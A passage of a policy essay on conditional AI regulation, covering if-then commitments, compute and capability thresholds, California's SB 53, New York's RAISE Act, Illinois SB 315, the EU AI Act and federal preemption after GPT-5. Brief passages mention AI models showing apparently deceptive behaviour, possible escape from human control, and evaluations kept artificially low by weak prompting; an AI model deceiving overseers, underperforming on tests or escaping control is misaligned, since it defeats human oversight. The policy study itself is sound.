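Governments could avoid much of the argument over GPT-5 by deciding in advance how to respond if AI gained particular capabilities. A launch, whether disappointing or impressive, would then change the rules only if it met a condition legislators had already set. This is conditional regulation, in which a company's duties begin, tighten or lapse when a stated measurement or event occurs. It would have been useful after both weak and strong releases. In August 2025 a lukewarm launch encouraged Sacks to talk of "a more normal logic", and eight months later one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, led the same White House to consider reviewing models before release.

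A conditional rule needs an indicator, someone to measure it, a threshold, a duty that begins when the indicator passes it, and a way to revise or end the rule. If legislators leave any of these vague, companies and officials will decide case by case, and the latest launch will probably influence their decisions.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the best-known design. A company or regulator commits in advance to require certain protections if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

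In his main example, the dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, is giving advice so good that a malicious person without deep expertise would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

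Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because that would mean letting volunteers make a weapon. Karnofsky lists several substitutes. Researchers could ask novices to attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless germ. They could have a human expert advise novices by chat, note where the novices most need help, and check whether a model gives equally good answers. Or they could quiz the model on biology, which is quick and cheap. Active Site's trial was close to the laboratory version, and it took long enough that companies had released better models by the time the results came out.

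The tests that are easy to run are less demanding than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may be safe too. Karnofsky therefore recommends requiring the protections when tests suggest the capability is near, as a buffer. OpenAI used much the same reasoning when it applied precautionary safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

Karnofsky hoped that such commitments would appeal to people who disagreed about timelines. Those who expect the capability soon would expect protections soon, while those who think it is far away would expect little more than some testing. Sacks's doubts about a rapid takeoff would have given him no reason to oppose a rule of this kind, though he might still have objected to the cost of the tests or to giving officials more power.

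Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, which would include most of what Kulveit and his colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment. A test of one model can't detect that citizens are losing influence over their government.

### Choosing an indicator

Thresholds are common in other areas of law. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, considers four types of threshold for AI.

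| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure becomes available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Poor guide to danger |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
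| The model's impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know |

The report recommends matching the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law against misuse would ideally base its threshold on the model's abilities, since they determine how much a criminal could do with it. But a company that learns only after training that the law covers its model can't go back and handle its training data differently. Outsiders should also be able to check the measurement. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. So few companies show any sign of complying that the New York rule may have little effect.

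Training compute is known before a model is released, and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. However, it is a poor measure of danger, because it doesn't reflect how people use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Some companies also now improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute works best as a cheap first filter. Models above the threshold might then have to take capability tests, and only those with worrying results would face expensive duties.

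The report also says that officials need a way to replace the metric as well as the number. A legislature that chose MMLU, a general knowledge test, would have been stuck with a metric that could hardly rise once models scored near 90 percent.

### Who can change the threshold

California's SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies it covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Companies above it have additional duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider how early and how easily a company can tell that the law covers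 it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria are nearly the same as those in Newsom's report.

The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains the review as a response to scope creep. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, including some well behind the frontier. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass another law to act on them. SB 1047 might have allowed faster changes, because amendments proposed in a California Assembly committee would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027.

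The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. Its strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office can also designate a model below that level based on factors such as benchmark results, training data size and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the office to models that the numerical criteria don't cover. In May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the European and Californian thresholds and three above both.

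The European approach is better at catching a dangerous small model, but it gives officials more discretion, which is what Sacks feared. California's approach is slower and more democratic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks the difference matters most for a federal law. It points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could update SB 53 fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree it needs changing. The group therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to adjust which models and developers a national law covers.

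### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. This distinction makes revising a threshold harder than it looks. Officials who want to know how close companies are to AGI can watch the few largest models, but those who want to stop novices from making smallpox have to worry about every model that can help a novice do it. The number of such models grows as costs fall. Toner writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

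SB 53's review is meant to keep the law's definition of a frontier model in line with the most advanced models. If the best models soon use 10^27 operations, the department might recommend raising the threshold, and the law would no longer cover models that can still help make a weapon. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the same dangerous capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about two years later. California could solve this by using compute to identify frontier models and separate capability tests to identify dangerous ones.

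Toner doesn't think governments can keep lowering the threshold forever, because they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. She proposes using the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone else, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments would use that time to help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying their release.

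Toner proposes a conditional rule that gives governments most of the duties. It takes effect when there is a clear forecast that criminals will soon have a particular capability, and she thought models had already met that condition for helping novices create known pathogens. She admits that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive at once, and she is much less confident that it would help with AI that escapes human control. By 2026, downloadable models were only about four months behind the most advanced ones, so governments that waited for a capability to appear before planning their defences had very little time to prepare.

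| Design | Indicator and threshold | Who measures | What follows | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's weapons example | Advice that gives a novice a substantial chance of success | The developer at first, later outside auditors too | Strong safeguards and security, or no release | Developers and regulators improve the tests with experience |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Safety disclosures and incident reports | A state department recommends and the legislature decides |
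| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation on other evidence | The developer and the AI Office | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | The AI Office can add smaller models |
| Toner's adaptation buffers | A clear forecast that a dangerous capability will spread | Companies and outside researchers | Public investment in defences | Each new capability starts a new buffer |

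### What legislative delay costs

Lawmakers who wait for a capability to appear before they start writing a law will regulate a later generation of models. METR's revised time horizon for GPT-5, 214 minutes, gives a rough idea of how much later. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

horizon after the delay = 214 minutes × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a legislature saw GPT-5 and took 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.9, to about 21 hours. At four months, which is closer to more recent estimates, it would grow by a factor of 22.6, to about 81 hours. When the law took effect, models would succeed half of the time at tasks that take a person about half a working week in the first case and two working weeks in the second.

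| Delay | If progress stopped at GPT-5 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6 hours | 6.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 months | 3.6 hours | 21 hours | 81 hours |
| 34 months | 3.6 hours | 103 hours | 1,291 hours |

California took 34 months to get from the launch of ChatGPT to SB 53, as Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out. The bottom row is not very reliable, since few exponential trends can be trusted that far ahead. Even the 18-month figures are very uncertain. METR's margin of error for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, so the 21-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 48 hours, and the 81-hour figure anywhere from 44 to 181. Uncertainty about how good GPT-5 was therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about how fast its successors would improve.

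The table shows why "wait and see" depends so heavily on the pace of progress. Waiting 18 months would matter little if Sacks was right about a slowdown, but it would leave legislators far behind if he was wrong, and they wouldn't know which until most of the delay was over. A long time horizon on software tasks isn't dangerous in itself, though, and it doesn't measure whether a model can help with a weapon.

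### How a trigger would behave in a slowdown

Because legislating is slow, a legislature could instead pass a law before the capability arrives. For example, a law passed before GPT-5 came out could have applied to any company whose best model was found by an independent tester to have a time horizon of at least ten hours. After that finding, the company would have had 60 days to commission an outside audit and improve its protection against theft.

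GPT-5 would not have triggered these duties, and nobody would have needed to decide whether its launch was a failure. The duties would have begun after about ten months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or after about six months if it doubled every four, plus the 60 days in either case. If progress had stopped at GPT-5, the duties would never have begun, and companies would have paid only for the tests.

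During the 60 days, the horizon would rise from ten hours to about 12 or 14. If the legislature had waited for a ten-hour model and then spent 18 months on a law, the horizon would have reached 59 or 226 hours.

Progress might also stall after a model had crossed the threshold. In that case duties such as protecting the model should continue, because a model doesn't become safer when its successor is no better. They should end when defences have caught up, or when better evidence shows that the capability isn't very dangerous. Duties that depend on the speed of progress should be relaxed in a slowdown. For example, a law might require a safety report every month while horizons were doubling in less than four months, but only twice a year if doubling took more than a year.

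Measurement error complicates even this simple rule. A law that used METR's upper estimate would have applied to Claude Opus 4.5, and one that used the central estimate would have applied to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One that used the lower estimate would have applied to neither model. A sensible law would use the upper estimate for light duties such as an audit, and require much stronger evidence before blocking a model's release.

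### Where triggers fail

A law could have used a ten-hour threshold in 2026 but not a 40-hour one, because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, models would go from ten hours to 16 in less than three months. A law with several tiers would therefore need someone to keep writing and funding harder tasks. It would also need to specify which version of the test counts, because a revision as large as the one METR made to GPT-5's score could start or end a legal duty by accident.

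Companies can also distort the tests. At present they mostly want high scores, and Karnofsky warns that a model may do well only because it has memorised similar problems. If high scores on certain tests led to audits and delays, companies would have a reason to want low scores on those tests. They could get them without cheating openly, by giving the model poor instructions or too few tools. A regulator would need skilled outside testers who tried hard to get the best performance out of the model, preferably on unpublished tasks.

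Compute thresholds also miss efficient models. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, though CSIS thinks the total cost of the work behind it was much higher. In an earlier version of the RAISE Act, New York's legislators tried to cover such models with a rule for distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one. CSIS thinks they later dropped the rule probably because they realised that developers could make small, powerful models by other methods that it didn't cover.

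Anthropic's pledge to pause failed because Anthropic could withdraw it. In 2024, Karnofsky described a policy of pausing deployment and development as needed until the company had the protections that a model's capabilities required. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 didn't include that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

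Karnofsky had anticipated something similar. He suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause" for cases where a less careful company was close to building a more capable model. The argument for this is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards. But in early 2026 the top American companies were within about two months of one another, so hardly any of them had a significant lead. Under those conditions, the clause would apply in nearly every case where a pause might be needed.

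SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires large developers to define and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to comply with them, which gives a voluntary policy some legal force. But a company can change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that a company could even write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't consider them important. Having to explain changes publicly should discourage the most embarrassing ones, but it won't stop a company that thinks its competitors are about to overtake it. To prevent that, legislators would have to set a minimum standard themselves and apply it to all the leading companies.

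### Whether to wait for evidence

Some researchers think conditional rules wait too long. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating can delay necessary action. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and a rule that applies only once someone has proved a danger gives them a reason not to look for dangers. Newsom's report makes a related point about tobacco companies, which misled the public even though evidence of harm was available.

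The same worry came up more bluntly in a discussion of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a LessWrong post that suggests an international version of if-then commitments. The question there was whether countries would "race to the brink" and hope they could stop when they got there. Another LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that conditions of this kind have already been met and people haven't acted on them. It suggests that someone in 2020 might have written that companies should pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. AI models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and companies haven't paused.

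The retroactive argument is weaker than it looks, because its writer chose the conditions after knowing what had happened. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" could also describe anything from a harmless lie in a laboratory test to a real attempt to escape control. In 2023, people would probably have argued about whether anyone had broken a rule that vague. But the post is right that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write down precise conditions early.

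Transformer's criticism of Dario Amodei is harder to answer. In a January 2026 essay, he recommended starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 to produce evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer pointed out that Amodei also thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. It argued that legislators who had needed almost three years to pass a fairly light transparency law were unlikely to pass a tougher one in time.

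Conditional regulation can meet most of this objection if the testing and reporting duties apply from the start and only the expensive duties wait for a trigger. Legislators would write the stricter stage into the same law, so they wouldn't have to pass another one in a hurry. Companies that failed to run the required tests could face the stricter duties automatically, so they would no longer gain by skipping the tests. This still wouldn't protect against a takeoff inside a company between tests. Anyone who thinks such a takeoff is likely has good reason to want limits that don't depend on a trigger.

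The opposite objection is that conditions turn speculative fears into law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments need an especially strong justification to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened. They cite a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The federal government also tried to limit encryption because criminals might use it, but later relaxed those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An AI law that named a particular disaster could similarly commit the state to acting on a mistaken fear, and the agency that ran the tests would have an interest in sustaining that fear.

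If-then rules address part of this criticism better than most regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that demands for control will keep growing unless advocates say where they would stop, and a written threshold requires advocates to do that. They also object to governments acting through emergency orders, whereas a legislature can debate a conditional rule through its normal process. If the feared capability never arrives, the main burden is the testing. But the rule would still restrict companies for crimes that other people might commit, and it could take effect when there is no real danger. CSIS suggests, for example, that models above California's compute threshold might go for months without a serious incident.

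An expiry date would help remove rules based on mistaken fears. The stricter duties could lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed them, and by then legislators would have incident reports and more trials like Active Site's to judge the duties by. If novices with the best models still did no better than novices with the internet alone, legislators could raise the threshold or let the duty lapse. This would work better in California than in Congress, where a useful rule might expire because of gridlock.

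## The slowdown argument and state AI laws

California's legislature gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September 2025, just over five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. The bill was the first real opportunity to use the slowdown argument to influence a law on frontier models. In August, Transformer had predicted that policymakers would "no doubt pick up on" the story of a slowdown, and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent as a result.

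Some of what happened next fits that prediction. Within a month of the launch, legislators had dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But they amend many bills in late August and early September, just before the session ends, so the timing is very weak evidence. A statement from a legislator or governor that slower progress was a reason for an amendment, a vote or a veto would be much better evidence. An opposition letter that cited GPT-5 would at least show lobbyists had tried the argument.

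### How SB 53 became a transparency bill

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier failed to enact a much stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model did serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

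After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Wiener started again with a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition, and the full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. In early July 2025, after Newsom's expert group published its report, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill into "a broader effort to boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). So by a month before GPT-5's release, he had already given up most of what made SB 1047 controversial.

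### The late amendments

The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and covered developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By 5 September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, and had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

Smaller changes mostly helped the companies too. Developers would no longer have to publish summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and would instead send them in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Contractors, who include many of the people who test models for AI companies, lost their whistleblower protection. The ban on misleading statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But one amendment required smaller companies to publish basic information about any model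 above the law's computing threshold.

Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee on 11 September that the last round of changes came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and others with a stake in the bill (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Neither he nor the staff mentioned slower AI progress.

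The lower penalty made the law a much weaker financial threat. At its 2025 revenue rate, OpenAI took in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes. The cap applies to each violation, but even several fines would be small for the largest developers. SB 53 therefore relies mainly on publicity and on employees who report problems. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* suggested that the law might also help people who sue after an accident. If a company had ignored its published safety policy, they could use the policy to argue that the company hadn't taken reasonable care.

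### What the opponents argued

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter that committee staff reproduced, they called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They thought quarterly reports on internal models were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might obtain them. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and to a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, when the facts might still be unclear. They had already raised their concern about the deadline in a letter of 12 July, nearly four weeks before GPT-5 came out.

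Their complaint about small companies does not fit well with the slowdown argument. They wrote that small developers such as DeepSeek could build "hugely influential and potentially risky models", and that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. A lobbyist who wanted legislators to stop worrying about dangerous AI would have been unlikely to point out that more companies could build it.

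Other opponents worked mostly in private. Transformer heard that they were complaining in Wiener's office about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. A year earlier, opponents such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that SB 1047's liability rules might harm small startups. SB 53 had no such rules, so the industry found new objections. Since it changed its arguments so readily, it would presumably have cited GPT-5 if it had expected that to help.

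The trade groups had a good reason not to tell legislators that AI had stopped improving, since they represented technology companies that would not have wanted lobbyists to say so. The joint letter instead mentions "the immense promise of this technology." Sacks could praise the leading companies and still call AGI overhyped, but that message would be awkward coming from the companies' own lobbyists.

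Among the bill's supporters, Anthropic did raise the pace of progress. The only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, it wrote that it would have preferred a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support SB 53, since it already did most of what the bill required and rivals that did less would have to catch up. The other supporters included labour unions, children's advocates and the AI Futures Project, and many of them had no obvious stake in whether a takeoff was near.

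### The hearing, the votes and the signature

At the September hearing, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, came closest to discussing where AI was heading. She said nobody really knew, and asked how legislators could be sure they wouldn't stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster would provoke a harsher reaction, which would harm innovation more than a light law now. When Dixon asked what the worst case was, he mentioned chemical and biological weapons and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid. Nobody brought up GPT-5, and the committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

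The staff analysis before the committee took nearly the opposite view from Sacks. It describes progress as "rapid", cites *AI 2027* and suggests that the finish line in the race to AGI "may not be far away", though it acknowledges that some experts doubt this. However, it calls o3 "recently released" and doesn't mention GPT-5. Staff probably reused passages written before August, since an opponent thanked them at the hearing for the quick turnaround. The omission is therefore poor evidence that they considered and rejected the slowdown argument.

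The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, according to Plural Policy. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). No senator had voted against the bill in the spring, when it covered whistleblowers and a computing cluster. The senators were now voting on disclosure duties that several business groups opposed, so the eight votes against don't necessarily show growing scepticism about AI risk.

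Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) discusses balancing safety with innovation and the lack of a federal framework. It does not discuss whether the trajectory of AI had changed, although he had asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" when he vetoed SB 1047. On duplication, he encouraged the legislature to align the law with any future federal standards that were at least as protective. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. The California Legislature also specified that the law overrides any city or county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since the start of 2025, so California would not have a patchwork of local rules.

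None of these documents cites GPT-5 or a plateau in AI progress. Someone may have used the argument in a floor speech or a private meeting, but the reasons people gave in writing and at the hearing are enough to explain the amendments.

### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the law's computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send them monthly updates on how it is addressing those concerns.

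A smaller company above the computing threshold has to publish much less, mainly the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It still has to report critical safety incidents, and it can't retaliate against employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger.

The law lets companies decide what their safety measures contain. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law so that companies would compete on equal terms. Letting companies choose their own measures makes violations hard to detect. Transformer observed that without auditors, the state would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company choosing to speak up.

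### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, so they could not have taken that model into account. The version they passed applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training. These companies had to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, or face penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

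Salib lists four objections that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made at the time: the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general lacked resources, important terms were vague, and there might be too few independent auditors to check compliance. Frazier also preferred a single federal law. Salib answered that nearly all of these objections would apply to any law, that one state's law couldn't create a patchwork by itself, and that other states could copy it more easily than they could write a conflicting one. Neither side's arguments depended on the release of GPT-5.

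Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, four months after the launch, having negotiated changes that the legislature enacted in 2026. CSIS reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped from the text she signed. New York also reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

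Most of these changes brought New York's law closer to California's, though they could also reflect lower expectations about AI. The amended act uses California's computing threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk. Adopting that definition lowered the required number of victims from 100 to just over 50, which is hard to explain by a belief that AI was less dangerous than it had seemed in June. Salib's prediction that states would copy one another had largely come true, except that New York was the state that copied. The two laws still differ on details such as reporting deadlines.

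### Illinois and independent audits

By the middle of 2026, Illinois had approved SB 315, which shares the basic structure of the California and New York laws. Frontier developers have to adopt and publish a safety framework, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. The Illinois law also includes the outside evaluation that California dropped in the month after GPT-5 came out.

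This makes it hard to argue that states were steadily losing interest in frontier safety. The order of events isn't enough to show that GPT-5 caused the removal of audits in California. Nor can advocates of regulation conclude that a powerful model revived the demand for audits just because Illinois acted after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

The Illinois law gives some support to the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a developer that sells in all three states now needs an audit for one of them. Following the strictest rule everywhere would be fairly easy with three similar laws, but harder if other states adopted incompatible standards for what an auditor must examine.

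Mandatory audits also raise Frazier's question about who will do them. In 2025, California legislators considered two bills that partly addressed it. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that earned a certificate. Both ideas predate GPT-5. Enrolment would mainly bind the auditors, and because certification was voluntary, it would affect only developers that wanted the protection.

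| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train; operators of computing clusters | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, release none that poses an unreasonable risk | Required |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, protect whistleblowers | Companies disclose how far they use it |
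| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended 2026) | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Companies disclose how far they use it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce risks | Required |

### Why the argument left so little trace

The simplest explanation is that the slowdown argument had little influence in the states. California's legislature has a large Democratic majority, which had no particular reason to take its view of AI from one of President Trump's advisers. MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills across the country in early July and 1,093 in September, when it published *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). But most state legislatures finish work before the summer, so these figures couldn't have fallen much whatever people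 thought of GPT-5.

Lobbying probably explains the late amendments better than the slowdown argument does. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media supported the bill, said of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry." Newsom still signed the bill, though the lobbying may have helped weaken it. Crediting the slowdown argument with those changes would require evidence that the lobbyists used it, and their known complaints were about cost, secrecy and conflicting rules.

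The best explanation for the bill's overall shape is that Wiener had narrowed it before the launch. CSIS finds the same pattern across the country, where the most demanding proposals failed and modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The slowdown argument has little force against a law this light, because even someone who doubts a takeoff is coming might want companies to disclose how they test their models. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, doubted that the new disclosures would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but added, "That doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." He gave SB 53 a 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of September.

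GPT-5 could still have influenced state AI laws in a way that nobody recorded. If it had been as startling as Altman had suggested, voters might have been more alarmed, and Wiener might have had enough support to keep the audits. This is plausible because earlier models helped create the demand for these laws. But the model's reception could have had this effect even if Sacks's argument persuaded no legislators.

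## The slowdown argument and federal AI policy

Sacks and Krishnan worked in the White House, so the slowdown argument had a better chance of changing policy in Washington than in Sacramento. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Transformer warned that the worst consequence of the launch might be a false sense of security among people like Sacks. If the warning was right, federal officials should have become less willing to regulate frontier AI after August 2025, or at least started citing slow progress as a reason not to regulate it.

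### Preemption before Mythos

The slowdown argument could hardly have made federal officials much less willing to regulate AI. The administration had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out on 1 July 2025. Later that month, in his speech announcing the AI Action Plan, Trump called for a federal framework that would override state rules. Dean Ball brought up the speech in an interview, quoted by Transformer, after he left the White House. But he said it would be "complete insanity" to grant a company preemption and protection from lawsuits merely for publishing some documents about its models.

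Senator Ted Cruz's next proposal probably predates GPT-5 as well. Transformer reported in the same mid-August issue that he was preparing a bill to let companies using AI apply for waivers from regulations and planned to advance it in the autumn. Senate staff rarely start and draft a bill within a week, so the launch is unlikely to have prompted it.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, an attempt to do some of what Congress had refused to do by law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main parts. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and he cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied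 that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order therefore had to rely on lawsuits and on withholding federal funding, which the Action Plan had already proposed in July.

Krishnan helped craft the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. He and Sacks defended the policy by citing the number of state laws and the race with China. Neither argument depends on AI progress being slow, and a race is usually more urgent when progress is fast.

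The Justice Department also invoked the AI race in court when it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI Act. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and "jeopardizes the United States' position as the global AI leader". Colorado's governor, who had already planned to revise the act, signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled.

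In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to rely on the regulators that already oversee particular industries rather than create a new body to make rules for AI. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* objected that this would leave nobody in charge of the risk that AI might help make bioweapons, carry out cyberattacks by itself or behave in ways people can't control. This gap is probably where the slowdown argument is most likely to have affected a federal document, since an official who believed Sacks about the pace of AI could have thought the gap acceptable. But an official who simply disliked new agencies would have left the same gap.

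Meanwhile, officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills requiring safety and transparency measures from AI companies, according to an April 2026 Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A Wall Street Journal report summarised by Transformer also named Florida, Utah, Missouri and Louisiana. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill that year that would have made companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. It's unclear whether he did so because of pressure from Washington, and he plans to bring the bill back.

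Industry groups supported preemption mainly on grounds of cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and deserves little weight as a forecast. But it shows that the association expects AI adoption to bring in substantial revenue and is not arguing that the technology has stalled.

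### The response to Mythos

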